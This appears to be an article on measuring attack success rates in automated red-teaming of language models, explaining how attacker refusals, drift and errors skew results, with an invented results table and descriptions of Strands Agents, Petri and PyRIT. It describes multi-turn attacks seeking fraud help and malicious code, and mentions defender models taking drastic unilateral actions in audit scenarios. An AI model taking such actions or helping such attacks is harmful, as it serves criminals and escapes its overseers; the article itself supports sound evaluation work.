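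Reporting how long a conversation lasted is no substitute for reporting why it ended. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* defines a "give-up rate" as the share of runs that end within three steps, whatever the reason. That rate can therefore include runs ended by server errors, like the ones that cut short Claude's runs in the same study.

### A filled-in example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A tester runs one attacker, Model X, against defenders A and B, using 100 fraud objectives and 100 malicious-code objectives. The tester runs one conversation for each combination of objective and defender, with up to ten attack turns. If the attacker refuses, the software repeats the request once without changes, then ends the conversation if the attacker refuses again. It also ends a conversation if three messages in a row no longer pursue the objective.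 On 400 labelled messages, the refusal detector had 93 percent precision and 90 percent recall. The tester withholds the transcripts and the exact wording of the malicious-code objectives.

| Invented results | A, fraud | A, code | B, fraud | B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeded | 36 | 24 | 16 | 20 |
| Ten attacks without success | 60 | 60 | 78 | 22 |
| Ended by attacker refusal | 2 | 10 | 3 | 51 |
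| Ended by attacker drift | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Ended by technical error | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Average turn of the final refusal | 7 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Refusals overcome by a repeat request | 1 | 6 | 2 | 19 |
| Average real attacks in unsuccessful conversations | 9.8 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 5.2 |
| ASR, unfinished conversations as failures | 36% | 24% | 16% | 20% |
| ASR, unfinished conversations left out | 37.5% | 28.6% | 17.0% | 47.6% |
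| Bounds | 36 to 40% | 24 to 40% | 16 to 22% | 20 to 78% |

If the tester counted unfinished conversations as failed attacks and published only the overall ASRs, readers would see 30 percent for A and 18 percent for B. The 12-point gap, with a 95 percent interval of about 4 to 20 points, would look like clear evidence that B is safer.

The full table supports that claim for fraud. Even if all six unfinished fraud conversations with B had succeeded and none of the four with A had, the ASR would still be 14 points higher against A, with an interval of about 2 to 26. For malicious code, B looks slightly safer than A if the tester counts the 58 unfinished conversations with B as failed attacks, and much less safe if the tester leaves them out.

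The strongest sentence the table supports is therefore: "Within ten attacks by Model X, fraud attacks succeeded less often against defender B (16 to 22 percent) than against defender A (36 to 40 percent), but the test doesn't show which defender better resists requests for malicious code." The sentence names Model X because another attacker might reverse the order. The ranges account only for the unfinished conversations, so the tester should also report confidence intervals.

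### What current tools and developers disclose

Strands Agents' *Attack strategies* describes how the toolkit handles attacker refusals. A model checks every attacker message before the defender receives it. If the attacker has declined the role, the attack stops and the software saves the refusal in the transcript. A blank or unreadable reply also stops the attack but leaves no refusal in the transcript, so the tester can tell the two apart. This distinction is useful because the toolkit's default attacker is a Claude model that may decline, as Strands Agents' *Red teaming quickstart* warns.

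The software marks a refused attack as "errored", leaves it out of the ASR and prints how many it excluded. One sample summary gives 3 successes in 5 attacks, or 60 percent, with one errored attack excluded. A reader can calculate from this that the rate would have been 50 percent (3 of 6) if the excluded attack had failed and 67 percent (4 of 6) if it had succeeded. An earlier version of Strands Agents' documentation listed only two possible results, a breach or a successful defence.

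The rule still pushes the ASR upwards, because it leaves out only attacks that hadn't yet succeeded. The result for a whole test case can also mislead. When one attack method fails and the other is errored, Strands Agents' sample report lists the case as "ok", although the defender faced only one of the two attacks in full. A tester who analyses the results in code has to avoid the field called "passed", which is true for every errored attack.

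Petri takes a broader approach, keeping each transcript with the attacker's reasoning and having the judge score the quality of the test as well as the defender's behaviour. One of these scores shows whether the attacker failed to set up a coherent scenario. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises testers to check such scores first and to "drop or re-run" conversations in which the test itself went wrong. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* repeats the advice. Neither guide mentions attacker refusals. A refusal on turn 1 would probably count as a failed scenario, but a refusal on turn 12 of a well-built scenario might not. Dropping conversations can give a different ASR from re-running them, so a tester who follows the advice should report which they did and how often for each defender.

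A short Petri conversation is hard to interpret without its transcript. According to Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, a conversation runs until the attacker ends it or reaches the turn limit, and an attacker may stop because it has finished or given up. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* warns that model providers may block accounts that generate too many harmful requests, which could also cut a test short.

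Microsoft's PyRIT is another open-source red-teaming tool. Microsoft's *Multi-Turn Attacks* recommends using it with an attacker that has no content moderation, so that the attacker doesn't refuse. For each attack, PyRIT stores the number of turns and an outcome of success, failure or undetermined, with an optional reason. Microsoft's list of stored data has no separate field for attacker refusals and doesn't specify which outcome a refused attack should get. A tester could record refusals in the reason field.

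PyRIT's printed results contain less than its database. The sample printouts give the objective, the number of turns, the outcome and the conversation with the defender, but not the attacker's name or the turn limit. One shows a failed attack that lasted two turns. The limit was two, but this is given only in the accompanying code, so a reader of the printout alone couldn't rule out that the attacker had quit. A reader would look for a refusal in the attacker's own conversation, but Microsoft says the printout also leaves that out by default.

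Developers can publish detailed results without reporting how often the attacker refused. For Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), five named models attacked 14 defenders, and the same five judged the results. Anthropic breaks down the scores by attacker and describes several faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro confused its role with the defender's about 10 percent of the time, and it made at least one malformed request to the software in about 30 percent of transcripts. These faults became less common after Anthropic changed the set-up. However, Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for any of the five attackers.

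Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) names its two attackers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and all three judges. Each attacker ran 181 instructions once against every defender, for 362 transcripts per defender. Some transcripts may have contained attacker refusals, but Anthropic doesn't report how many did or what happened to those transcripts.

After Anthropic made the scenarios more realistic, several defenders took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some defenders had probably overlooked the planted opportunities to misbehave, which were now less obvious. The lower scores were therefore not clear evidence of better behaviour.

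Anthropic has also used automated attackers for its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Readers of any system card that relies on such attackers should check whether it names the attacker, reports the attacker's refusals and explains how the affected transcripts were handled.

### Reading a report that leaves out refusals

The average length of the conversations is a good place to start. If no turns are missing, every unsuccessful conversation lasts for all T planned turns and every successful one lasts for at least one. The average length must then be at least

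T − ASR × (T − 1)

Suppose a report gives an ASR of 20 percent for 100 conversations of up to ten turns. Each successful attack takes at least one turn and the other 80 conversations should run for all ten, so the average length should be at least 8.2 turns. If the reported average is 7.1, at least 110 turns are missing. A conversation can lose at most ten turns, so at least 11 conversations ended early, and the upper bound on the ASR is at least 31 percent. If successful attacks took three turns on average, a complete test would have averaged 8.6 turns, so at least 150 turns are missing and at least 15 conversations were unfinished. The number of unfinished conversations could be much higher, since each of the 80 unsuccessful ones might have lost a turn or two.

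This calculation can reveal missing turns but can't rule out refusals, because the reported length may include turns on which the attacker refused. The software that Sheoran and Hao used had no refusal detection and passed the attacker's refusals to the defender as ordinary messages, so every conversation had its full four turns. Owiredu-Ashley's average lengths also included refused turns, but a separate chart showed the refusals in each conversation, so they could be recounted.

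Next, the reader can compare the attacker's refusals with the defender's unsafe replies turn by turn. When Claude attacked another copy of itself in Sheoran and Hao's test, the attacker refused 8 percent of the time on turn 2, 32 percent on turn 3 and 54 percent on turn 4. The share of all replies that were unsafe was 49, 28 and 34 percent on these turns. If all the replies to refusals were safe, the share of real attacks that drew an unsafe reply was 54, 41 and 73 percent, which makes turn 4 the most dangerous, even though the unadjusted figures make the defender look more careful after turn 2.

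The recalculated figures are uncertain, partly because the attacker may have continued mainly in conversations that were going well. Sheoran and Hao publish the attacker's refusals for each turn and mark turns 3 and 4 as contaminated, so readers can see the problem. They also call turn 2 a critical point for safety measures, because in this part of the test 74 percent of the most serious failures that followed a safe first reply happened on that turn. They rightly advise caution, because the refusals could have prevented later failures. If a report shows a similar early peak but no refusal counts, readers can't conclude that the early turns are the most dangerous.

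Other warning signs are easier to check:

- The attacker is a safety-trained commercial model, and the report doesn't mention refusals at all.
- The number of results is smaller than the number of objectives multiplied by the number of runs, or it differs between defenders.
- One defender has an ASR near zero on a sensitive subject, with unusually short conversations.
- A defender's score improved after the tester changed the attacker or the testing software.

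If the tester has released the logs, the reader can start with the shortest unsuccessful conversations and read the attacker's last message in each. The reader needs the attacker's side of the log, because a message that the software held back never appears on the defender's side. Petri displays the defender's view by default but lets the reader switch. Meridian Labs explains how to run a new judge on saved transcripts without repeating the attacks, so a reader could use one to look for attacker refusals in an old test.

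Without logs or refusal counts, a reader can still rely on the successes, as long as the judge was accurate. An attacker that broke a defender in 40 of 100 conversations has shown that the defender is vulnerable, however often the attacker refused in the others. A low ASR is much weaker evidence. It does not show that the defender withstood the planned number of attacks, that it is safer than another defender, or that a new safeguard caused an improvement. It is worth asking the tester how many conversations with each defender ended in each way, since these counts would settle many of the doubts and contain no attack text.

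### The risks and costs of disclosure

The main danger lies in the transcripts. Strands Agents warns that transcripts of successful attacks can contain the content the attacker was trying to obtain, such as working malicious code. Someone could also reuse the attack messages against the same defender, as Jain and colleagues' replays showed. If a developer trained its next model on published attacks, the model would do well on a repeat of the test but might not resist new attacks.

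Counts of refusals, lengths and endings carry much less risk, but still some. A detailed table of successes shows which model is most likely to help with which kind of crime, and the refusal rates show which attacker will write the messages. For the most dangerous subjects, a tester can combine objectives into broad groups and delay publication until the defender's developer has had time to respond. The groups should not be so broad that they hide uneven refusals. In the invented example, a single total for fraud and malicious code would hide the main problem.

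A tester can also publish a log that leaves out the text of the messages. Each row would contain a conversation number, the defender, a broad category of objective, the turn, the type of attacker message (attack, refusal, drift or error) and the judge's score. Other researchers could use the log to recalculate every ASR and bound, but they couldn't check whether the detector and judge had labelled the messages correctly. The tester can let a few independent reviewers check the labels against a sample of full transcripts, including some that the detector didn't flag.

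The extra work is modest for a tester who plans it in advance. Strands Agents' refusal check adds one model call for each attacker message, and two people can label a few hundred messages in a day or two. Refusals are harder to reconstruct afterwards if the software didn't save the attacker's messages. A tester who can't publish the attacker's name or the refusal counts should at least say that they exist and explain why they are missing.
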